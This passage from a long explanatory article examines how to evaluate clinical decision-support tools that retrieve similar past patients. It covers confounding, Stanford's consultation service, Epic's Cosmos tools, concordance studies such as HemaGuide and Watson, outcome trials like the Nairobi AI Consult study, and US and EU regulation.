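They learned from the search how often clots occurred, but not whether the anticoagulant would prevent one in this girl or how likely it was to make her bleed. For that they had to rely on existing knowledge about anticoagulants. Using the archive to estimate the risk of a clot was sensible, because doing so doesn't require comparing treatments and is therefore less prone to confounding by indication. However, children who were already taking an anticoagulant could make the risk look lower than it was.

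In 2014 Longhurst, with Robert Harrington and Nigam Shah, proposed making such searches routine by adding a "green button" to the hospital's record software. A doctor whose patient didn't fit the published evidence could press it to see how similar patients had fared.

Stanford then built a version that relied more on staff than on automation. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first 100 requests, which 53 clinicians sent between 2017 and 2019. After a doctor emailed a question, a clinician on the team interviewed the doctor to define the patients, treatments, outcome and period. A data specialist then gathered the matching patients' data from Stanford's records, which covered 3.1 million people, or from one of two much larger collections of insurance claims. A data scientist analysed the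 data, and the team explained the written report in person. The median request took five days, and the team estimated the cost at about $550 per request.

When a doctor wanted to compare treatments, the team matched patients in two ways and reported both results. The simpler method matched them on age, sex, length of record and the year they entered the comparison. The other used a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient would receive one treatment rather than the other, given the diagnoses, procedures and drugs already on record. In the invented example, fit patients had an 80% chance of receiving A and frail patients a 20% chance. Matching patients with equal scores would compare fit patients with fit patients and frail with frail, and B would have better results. If the records contained no information about fitness, fit and frail patients would have the same scores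 and A would still appear better.

The Stanford score used only information from before the treatment. Matching on later events as well would hide part of the treatment's effect. If surgery damages kidney function, for example, pairing patients whose kidneys worked equally well a year later would conceal the damage. A similarity search that embeds each past patient's whole record could make this mistake without anyone noticing.

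### How reliable the consultations were

Callahan and colleagues first tested their code on eight artificial datasets of 10,000 patients each, four with a real treatment effect and four without. With propensity matching, the code gave the right answer for all eight, including the two in which one characteristic influenced both the choice of treatment and survival. That characteristic was in the data, so the test showed that the calculation worked but did not show whether real records contain everything it needs.

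A harder test used real Stanford records and two published lists of drug-outcome pairs believed to be unrelated. The method found a statistically significant link for 27 of 137 pairs on one list (20%) and 7 of 42 on the other (17%). Chance alone would produce about 5%. Some entries on the lists may be wrong, but most of the excess probably comes from confounding and other errors that the matching didn't remove. A doctor who reads that one drug carries a higher risk than another should keep this rate of false alarms in mind, since it occurred even with a method designed to avoid them.

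The team also repeated its treatment comparisons in two collections of insurance claims. The results agreed with Stanford's for 40 of 59 outcomes in one collection (68%) and 39 of 53 in the other (74%). Results counted as agreeing if both showed a significant effect in the same direction or neither showed a significant effect. This agreement is only limited support for a treatment effect, because if doctors everywhere give treatment A to fitter patients, A will look better in every database.

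One request concerned a patient with melanoma whose herpes infection flared up after treatment with nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. Anyone who retrieved only that patient's record might have blamed the drug. The team compared 587 similar patients and found that flare-ups were no more frequent with drugs of this type than with other cancer drugs.

Another request concerned a child with mononeuritis multiplex, in which separate nerves stop working properly. The team summarised the diagnoses and treatments of 118 patients of about the same age. The summary and further tests suggested that a virus had triggered the illness. The child's doctors tried steroids, and the child improved and went home. Callahan and colleagues rightly count this among the requests that changed a patient's care, but the child's improvement doesn't show that the steroids worked, because illnesses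 that follow a virus often improve without treatment.

The team completed 83 of the 100 requests. Most of the answers described what had happened to a group of patients, and 35 compared treatments. For 10 of the 83, the doctor said the answer would change the care of a current or future patient. No doctor said this about any of the 29 requests on outcomes of approved drugs, though many of those requests led to further research. Callahan and colleagues did not measure whether the service improved patients' outcomes, and they call for studies at several hospitals to do so.

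### Epic's Best Care Choices and Look-Alikes

Best Care Choices is closer to a green button than Epic's other tool based on similar patients. In 2022 Johnston Thayer, then Epic's director of clinical informatics and population health, explained the plan with an invented patient, Charlie, who has just been diagnosed with high blood pressure. Healthcare Innovation's *Epic to Pilot Decision Support Tools Using Real-World Data* reports that the doctor would see which drugs patients like Charlie had taken, and whether and by how much their blood pressure came down. Epic planned to start with high blood pressure and add other specialties later.

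Epic's descriptions of the tool imply a treatment effect. Its *Overview of Cosmos* (2023) promises to show "what's worked best for similar patients", including for decisions about whether to operate. Epic's *Cosmos* page now refers to how similar patients "responded" to treatments. Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, went further in a talk covered by WisBusiness in *Epic rolling out personalized care data tool this summer*. He suggested that a doctor could look at which drug was associated with the fewest strokes and heart attacks among similar patients and decide that "maybe we'll pick that medication instead".

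These are a company's claims about its product. Lindemann's example has the same structure as treatments A and B. Suppose doctors tend to give one blood-pressure drug to patients who have already had heart trouble. Those patients will have more strokes whatever they take, so the drug will look worse than it is. The tool could avoid this only by adjusting for why doctors prescribed each drug.

Epic's public descriptions don't explain whether it does. Thayer mentioned age, other illnesses and earlier treatments as making a patient like Charlie distinctive, but the descriptions don't cover how closely patients have to match, how the tool handles people who drop out of the records, or whether it displays a margin of error. Hospitals may know more, since Epic has a customer website with technical briefs on some of its other models.

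Other developers have published what their tools compare. *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* describes a tool that collects past treatment decisions for similar patients and groups them by what the doctor chose. For each option, it calculates how many decisions there were, how many patients later had their condition under control, and how that compares with leaving the treatment unchanged. It also tests whether the difference is statistically significant, correcting for the number of comparisons. This test accounts only for chance, so confounding could still distort the results.

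For the woman with the kidney tumour, Cosmos would have almost the opposite weakness to her hospital's image search. It holds ages, diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, which give some indication of fitness, but no clinical notes or images. A kidney tumour's width is often recorded only in a radiologist's written report. Howat and colleagues add that nobody has yet published a check of the accuracy of Cosmos's data on cancer stage.

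Epic's Look-Alikes tool lets a doctor with a puzzling patient search for similar ones and contact a clinician who has treated them. It covered 37 rare diseases when Allegheny Health Network in Pittsburgh adopted it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Allegheny Health Network turns to Epic's "Look-Alikes" tool*. That clinician can still mistake a recovery for proof that a treatment worked, but can also explain why they chose the treatment and what else they considered, which most archives don't record.

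Nobody appears to have published how many hospitals used either tool in 2026. Parkview Health, in Indiana, was one of the first to adopt decision tools based on Cosmos. In Becker's Hospital Review's *1 health system's path to Epic EHR excellence*, its chief medical informatics officer, Mark Mabus, calls Best Care Choices one of Epic's most promising innovations, but the article gives no results from it. When Cosmos began to reach hospitals in Ottawa in November 2025, the University of Ottawa listed Look-Alikes and special growth charts among the tools for clinicians but did not mention Best Care Choices. Howat and colleagues wrote in 2026 that decision tools based on Cosmos were still "being developed and evaluated" as hospitals began to connect them to their own records. The 5,143 active users they report are people with access to the research platform, not doctors using Best Care Choices.

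No independent evaluation of Best Care Choices or Look-Alikes appears to have been published. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) found 22 outside studies of seven Epic predictive models, but neither tool was among the seven. They could easily have missed a study of either one, because they included only studies that reported an area under the curve, a measure that suits a risk score better than a display of past treatments.

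The review gives hospitals a reason to want one. For three of the five models with more than one study, the pooled result was clearly below the figures Epic had reported. For example, the sepsis model scored 0.65, compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83, and the model that predicts death within a year scored 0.76, compared with 0.89. Results also varied widely between hospitals. These models predict events, so a hospital can eventually compare each prediction with what happened. It can't check in this way whether one drug works better than another, because nobody sees how the patient would have done on the other drug.

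### How close careful comparisons can come

Past records can still help in choosing treatments, because many decisions will never have a randomised trial, and trials often leave out older people and those with several illnesses. Researchers have become much better at avoiding the errors described here, mainly through target trial emulation, which Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016. In this method, researchers write a plan for the randomised trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as they can using existing records.

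The plan prevents many of the errors before anyone looks at the results. It defines who could have joined the trial, which excludes people who were never candidates for one of the treatments. Follow-up starts at the treatment decision for everyone. In the example of the useless operation, the 10 patients who died on the waiting list would therefore count in the operation group, and both groups would have 72% survival. The plan also lists the characteristics that influenced doctors' choices, so researchers can adjust for them.

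The RCT-DUPLICATE project has tested how well this works by imitating completed trials with insurance claims and comparing the results. Callahan and colleagues cite its first findings as showing 60% to 80% agreement. They also cite an estimate that randomised trials agree with each other 67% to 87% of the time, so perfect agreement could not be expected. On these figures, a careful analysis of records agrees with a trial nearly as often as a second trial would.

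That is a strong argument for well-designed studies of past patients, but it is less reassuring for a doctor whose patient no trial covers. Researchers can only measure agreement where a trial already exists, and they use that trial's plan to choose patients and outcomes. For a new question, they have no plan to copy and no result to check against. Surgery is also harder to study this way than most choices between two pills, because surgeons decide partly on how robust a patient seems in the consulting room, and insurance claims contain little about that.

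The comparison also depends on the work put into the plan. The table below sets out a target trial for the woman's choice between surveillance and an operation, next to what her ranked list provides.

| Part of the plan | Target trial | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with one kidney tumour up to 4 cm, no spread, and fit for either option | The five whose scans are most like hers |
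| Treatments | Surveillance or removal of part of the kidney | Two kinds of operation, no surveillance |
| Start of follow-up | The day of the decision, for everyone | Not stated |
| Adjustment | Age, fitness, kidney function and tumour size | None |
| Outcome | Alive without spread at five years | Last known state, at anything from 4 months to 5 years, and missing for one patient |
| Result | A difference between two groups, with a margin of error | Separate outcomes for individual patients |

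A better similarity score would improve only the first row, and only partly. Software could still start a proper comparison with retrieval, finding candidates quickly and then applying the rest of the plan to them. Stanford's service worked roughly like this, with a fast search followed by several days of human work.

The woman's own hospital couldn't carry out the comparison even with Stanford's staff, because its archive leaves out patients who had surveillance. The European guideline's registry analysis of people aged 60 or younger comes much closer to her target trial. Unlike her list, it includes people who made each of the choices she is considering, though confounding remains possible.

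## How to test recommendations against patient outcomes

A good comparison of surveillance with surgery would help the woman's doctors choose her treatment. It wouldn't tell them whether their software improves such choices. Developers support their products with evidence for five different claims:

| Claim | How a developer could test it for kidney tumours |
|---|---|
| The retrieved cases look like the query patient | Ask radiologists to rate the resemblance, or calculate precision at k |
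| The recommendation matches expert decisions | Compare it with what a tumour board decided |
| The diagnosis matches the reference standard, the best available proof of the true diagnosis | Compare it with what a pathologist found in the tissue |
| Clinicians decide better | Compare the decisions of clinicians who have the software with those of clinicians who don't |
| Patients do better | Follow the patients of both groups of clinicians |

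Each claim can be true while the next one is false. The software could find five tumours that look exactly like the woman's and recommend removing the whole kidney because surgeons did that for all five patients. Her own tumour board might well prefer a smaller operation or surveillance. Even if the board agreed with the software, both could be wrong because the tumour was benign, and nobody would know until a pathologist examined it.

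An accurate diagnosis may also leave decisions unchanged, because the doctors already knew it or didn't believe it. Even a better decision may not improve the patient's health if the treatment works poorly or the patient would have recovered anyway.

A product can also fail one test and pass a later one. Software that often disagreed with tumour boards could still be good for patients if the boards were often wrong.

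### HemaGuide's agreement with tumour boards

Concordance is agreement between a tool's recommendation and what experts decided. Some of the most detailed recent evidence on concordance comes from HemaGuide, the German system for blood cancers. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, it turns a patient's documents into a structured summary and then selects one of three modes. Guideline mode follows flowcharts, and molecular mode interprets mutations. Only the third mode, advanced mode, retrieves similar patients from a memory of more than 2,000 tumour-board discussions.

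Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, report three main tests:

| Test | Cases | Concordance with the tumour board |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with six language models | 45 highly complex cases | Substantially higher with HemaGuide than with the language models alone |
| Second academic centre | 555 cases, 47 types of blood disease | 81.8% |
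| One-month silent trial | 64 consecutive cases | 82.8% |

The experts who scored the benchmark didn't know which system had written each answer. The researchers found invented information in two of the 664 cases. In a small simulated study, resident physicians who used HemaGuide agreed with the board nearly as often as senior physicians did.

The percentages cover all three modes together, so they don't show how much the retrieved cases contributed. Zoller and colleagues also compared 11 versions of the system, from a plain language model to the full program. They found that different components helped with different types of case, and that no single component was enough for every type.

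In the silent trial, HemaGuide processed current cases alongside the doctors without influencing their decisions, according to *New AI System Provides Treatment Recommendations for Complex Blood Cancers* from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where much of the team works. This is a useful safeguard, because nobody can tune software to decisions that doctors haven't made yet. But HemaGuide influenced no decisions, so it couldn't have affected patient outcomes. The trial was also small, and HemaGuide's agreement with the doctors in 53 of 64 cases is compatible with a true rate between about 72% and 90%.

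The team is preparing a clinical trial to test whether HemaGuide improves quality of care and patients' long-term outcomes. Until results are available, the evidence for HemaGuide is mainly about its agreement with experts.

### When the experts may have been wrong

Suppose a tumour board chooses the best treatment for 90 of 100 patients, and software agrees with the board for 82 of them. The software could have chosen the best treatment for fewer patients than the board did, or for more.

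- At worst, it agrees with all 10 of the board's mistakes and is wrong in all 18 disagreements. It has then chosen the best treatment for 72 patients.
- At best, it corrects all 10 mistakes and is wrong in the other 8 disagreements. It has then chosen the best treatment for 92 patients.

Software that was right every time would have a concordance of only 90%, while software that copied every mistake would reach 100%.

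Testing against outcomes matters particularly for retrieval systems, because they can agree with past decisions by looking them up. In the invented archive of 80 kidney tumours, software that recommended surgery for everyone would agree with every decision, even though 16 of the tumours were benign. HemaGuide's result at a second centre partly addresses this problem, since the system wasn't simply repeating that centre's past decisions. However, doctors at two academic centres may share the same habits.

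Concordance is still worth measuring because doing so requires few resources, can expose bizarre recommendations before they reach a patient, and identifies the cases most worth examining. HemaGuide and the second centre's board disagreed in about 101 cases. A panel could review both recommendations for each of those patients without knowing which came from the software. It would also help to know how often two tumour boards agree about the same patients. Concordance of 82% is about as high as anyone could expect if the boards agree 80% of the time, but disappointing if they agree 95% of the time.

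IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known product to have spread on this kind of evidence. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train it, and hospitals in several Asian countries adopted it in the 2010s. In 2018 Somashekhar and colleagues reported in *Annals of Oncology* that it agreed with an Indian tumour board in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases.

A case counted as agreement if Watson recommended the board's treatment or listed it "for consideration". Because new treatments had appeared since the board's first decisions, it reviewed the cases where it and Watson disagreed, without seeing Watson's answers. It didn't review the cases where they had agreed, so the second review could only raise the concordance.

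Zhou and colleagues reported in *The Oncologist* in 2019 that Watson agreed with Chinese doctors on 96% of ovarian cancer cases but only 12% of stomach cancer cases, partly because treatment differed between China and the United States. Neither the 12% nor the 93% proves whether Watson's advice was good or bad.

In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. It also reported that the specialists had trained Watson on a small number of invented patients. IBM later withdrew the product. No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether patients did better with it.

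Researchers still use concordance to evaluate newer software. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a 2026 comparison of ChatGPT with a tumour board in Hyderabad for 106 patients. The researchers found "moderate-to-high" agreement. This finding has the same limits as the Watson figures.

### Judging decisions with hindsight

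One way to avoid rewarding copied mistakes is to have experts review the original decisions. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for intensive care, using 930 half-hour periods from 94 hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, the database of Boston patients. Senior intensive-care physicians read each patient's whole record, including what happened later, and labelled what the staff should have done and avoided in each period. At least two physicians judged each period, and the researchers dropped periods on which the physicians disagreed. Language models then made recommendations using only the information available at the time.

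The physicians also rated 2,196 actions that hospital staff had actually taken. They considered 72% best practice, 22% acceptable and 5% potentially harmful. A model that copied the records perfectly would get full marks in an ordinary concordance test while repeating about 114 potentially harmful actions. (The sample favoured busy periods, so these shares don't describe intensive care in general.)

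The models did poorly. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a structured memory of the patient's stay and asked for five recommendations at a time. In 68% of periods, at least one recommendation matched an action the physicians endorsed, but on average 47% of the recommendations matched actions they had warned against. With a simpler system that retrieved five earlier periods, the figures were 48% and 23%. Counting only the matches with endorsed actions would have ranked the more dangerous system higher.

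Judging recommendations with hindsight can also be unfair. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the whole record, it matched the physicians almost perfectly on whether a patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, scoring 0.987 out of 1. With only the information available at the time, its best score was 0.365. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models are bad at combining evidence as it arrives, but some of the gap could also arise because nobody could have known the answer yet.

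The physicians' labels are still opinions, too. They saw what followed each action, but not what would have followed a different one.

Judging the woman's surgeons in hindsight would be especially unfair. Anyone who knows that a tumour was benign will be inclined to call its removal a mistake, even if the scan looked exactly like cancer. A review panel could reduce this problem by judging each decision twice. It would first use only the information the tumour board had, to assess the quality of the decision, and then add the pathology report and later records, to assess any harm to the patient.

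### What it took to measure outcomes in Nairobi

A trial in Kenya illustrates the extra work needed to find out whether patients do better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The tool uses a language model, GPT-4o, rather than retrieving past cases. It reads the clinician's notes during a visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

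The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. They randomised clinicians rather than individual patients because a clinician who had learned something from the tool could apply that knowledge to patients in the comparison group.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians then independently reviewed each reported event, and a third settled disagreements. Neither the callers nor the reviewers knew which patients' clinicians had used the tool.

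Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

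The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 329 and 24. If the clinics with more tool users also had more treatment failures, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was, as happened with treatment B in the earlier example.

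The tool had a clearer effect on what clinicians wrote. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a more favourable rating with the tool were 74% higher for the recorded diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same clinics also linked an almost identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. There is therefore fairly good evidence that clinicians' recorded decisions improved, but the effect on patients remains uncertain. Part of the improvement may also come from more complete notes, since reviewers can't see care that a clinician provided but didn't write down.

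Clinicians often followed the advice only in part. Reviewers rated 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed it in only 20% of those cases. A trial measures the combined effect of the software and the people who use it, so good advice does little to improve the result if clinicians don't follow it.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool but warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

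Patients joined the trial between April and July 2025, and much stronger models than GPT-4o were available by the time the results appeared. Any outcome trial of this kind of software will have the same problem. A hospital can't repeat the trial for every update, but it can rerun the cheaper tests of accuracy and decision-making and hold back any version that does worse than the one in the trial.

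### A trial for small kidney tumours

The woman's hospital could join a trial that uses much of the Nairobi design. It would enrol adults with a single kidney tumour of up to 4 cm that hasn't spread. The trial would randomise the urologists who advise them rather than individual patients, because a urologist who saw a retrieved cancer case for one patient might remember it when advising the next. Where a tumour board makes the decision, the trial would have to randomise whole boards and would need more hospitals.

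Both groups of urologists should have the guidelines, their usual reference sources and the option of a needle biopsy. Otherwise the trial would repeat a weakness of the reader studies that gave doctors nothing else to consult. A third group could see the starting probability of cancer for patients like theirs but no retrieved cases. This would show whether the cases add anything to that probability, but the trial would need 50% more patients.

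The trial would count both operations on benign tumours and missed cancers. It needs both counts because software could prevent all operations on benign tumours by recommending surveillance for everyone, or miss hardly any cancers by recommending surgery for everyone.

Researchers should report operations on benign tumours as a share of all enrolled patients, not of all operations. Suppose that 80 of every 100 enrolled patients now have surgery, and 20 of the removed tumours turn out to be benign. If the software led surgeons to operate on the other 20 patients too, and all of them had cancer, the benign share of operations would fall from 25% to 20%, although 20 of the 100 patients would still have had surgery for a benign tumour.

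To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% of patients, each group needs roughly this many people:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 902

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more exact formula gives 906.

Both formulas treat patients as independent, but patients of the same urologist are affected by that urologist's habits. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when a urologist's patients are no more alike in outcome than anyone else's and 1 when they all have the same outcome. With 30 patients per urologist and a correlation of 0.02, the number of patients has to rise by this factor:

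1 + (30 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.58

Each group then needs about 1,430 patients and 48 urologists. If 24 hospitals each enrolled 60 patients a year, recruitment would take two years. But the correlation is a guess, and if it were 0.05, each group would need about 2,220 patients. The researchers should estimate it from existing records before they start, because benign rates differed so much between the hospitals in the Korean series.

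Missed cancers are harder to count. Choosing surveillance for a small cancer isn't a mistake in itself. Researchers could therefore count a cancer as missed only if the urologist dismissed it as benign and stopped the scans, or if it spread or grew too large for surgeons to save part of the kidney. Patients in both groups would need scans on the same schedule, probably for at least five years. Otherwise, the group with more scans would appear to have more missed cancers.

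These events would also be rare. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% of patients would take about 3,800 people in each group, or about 6,000 after allowing for differences in the urologists' habits. A trial large enough to show fewer operations on benign tumours could therefore be too small to detect a few more missed cancers caused by the software. The researchers should decide beforehand how large an increase would be unacceptable, and report whether the trial could rule it out.

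They should also save every retrieved list, along with the urologist's plan before and after seeing it. They could then break down the overall result by whether most of the retrieved cases had the right diagnosis, at least for patients with tissue results.

### Diseases too rare for a large trial

Rare diseases don't have the thousands of patients a large trial needs, so requiring such a trial for every disease would mean never using the software where other evidence is weakest.

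But a trial can test the software across many diseases at once. Researchers could enrol everyone with a suspected rare lung disease, randomise their doctors, and count how many patients have the right diagnosis after six months. The Nairobi trial similarly pooled conditions ranging from infections to skin complaints. A pooled average could hide harm to patients with one disease, so researchers should also report the results for each disease separately, however uncertain the figures.

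Trials also need far fewer patients to detect large benefits. If the software raised the share of correct diagnoses from 40% to 60%, a trial would need just under 100 patients in each group, before allowing for similarities between patients of the same doctor. Some lung reader studies found gains at least that large. If the true gain were only from 40% to 45%, the trial would need about 1,530 patients in each group.

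Hospitals could also use the software in some months and not in others, in random order. Comparing each hospital with itself removes some of the variation and can reduce the number of patients needed. But doctors might remember retrieved cases during the months without the software, which would make its effect look smaller.

Treatment choices are harder to test. For a stable, long-lasting illness, one patient can sometimes try two drugs in random order, several times over, while doctors record the symptoms. This is called an n-of-1 trial, and it can't work for an irreversible operation such as removing a kidney. For those decisions, the best available evidence may come from international registries, analysed to emulate target trials.

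If none of this is possible, the developer can make the more modest claim that the software helps a doctor find a colleague who has treated the same disease, as Epic's Look-Alikes does. Such software doesn't recommend a treatment, and the doctor can tell the patient that nobody knows which option is better.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Neither American nor European rules generally require developers to prove that patients do better when doctors use this kind of software.

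In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts some decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exemption. Software must meet all of them:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images or certain other signals and patterns, such as heart tracings and genetic sequences.
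2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Software that searches for similar scans fails the first condition, so the woman's hospital is using a medical device. Software that searches only written records might qualify for the exemption, but FDA doesn't directly discuss retrieving past patients' records. One of its examples of exempt software compares a patient with similar people in a database. But FDA also expects "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, to support the relevance of patient information, and a hospital's record of its own past treatments may not be enough.

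The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The woman has at least two reasonable options, so this policy would not cover software that only advised her doctors to remove the kidney.

FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth condition by describing their data and validation results and warning users about missing information. It sets no minimum result and doesn't ask for patient outcomes. The guidance also doesn't cover the evidence that software needs once it counts as a device. FDA can ask for clinical data, but developers bring most imaging software to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing product, usually with accuracy tests or reader studies. On 7 January 2026, FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the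 clinical evaluation of software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

A second set of American rules covers the certification of health-record software. Since January 2025, certified products that offer predictive tools have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its intended patients, training data, known risks and performance (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The rule that introduced the list required developers to include any evaluation of the tool's effect on outcomes such as deaths or length of stay, but they could state that they had none.

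ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, is now abolishing this requirement through its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule eliminates these "model cards". Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027. After that, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask the supplier for it, preferably before signing a contract.

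The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and classifies it by how much harm a wrong decision could cause. A search tool that could lead to unnecessary kidney surgery would probably belong in class IIb, the second-highest class, or in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Developers must evaluate their product using clinical data and continue to collect data after it goes on sale. Class III products generally also need a clinical investigation (a study in people).

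These rules come closer to requiring outcome evidence, because developers have to show a clinical benefit. But the regulation defines clinical benefit to include better diagnosis and patient management as well as better health. A developer could therefore meet the requirement with evidence of accurate diagnosis, and even a clinical investigation doesn't have to be a randomised trial.

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to manage risks, check the quality of their data, test accuracy and design for human oversight. The act mentions automation bias as something the people overseeing a system should watch for. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products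 that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, developers will still be able to comply without comparing the health of patients whose doctors use the software with that of patients whose doctors don't.
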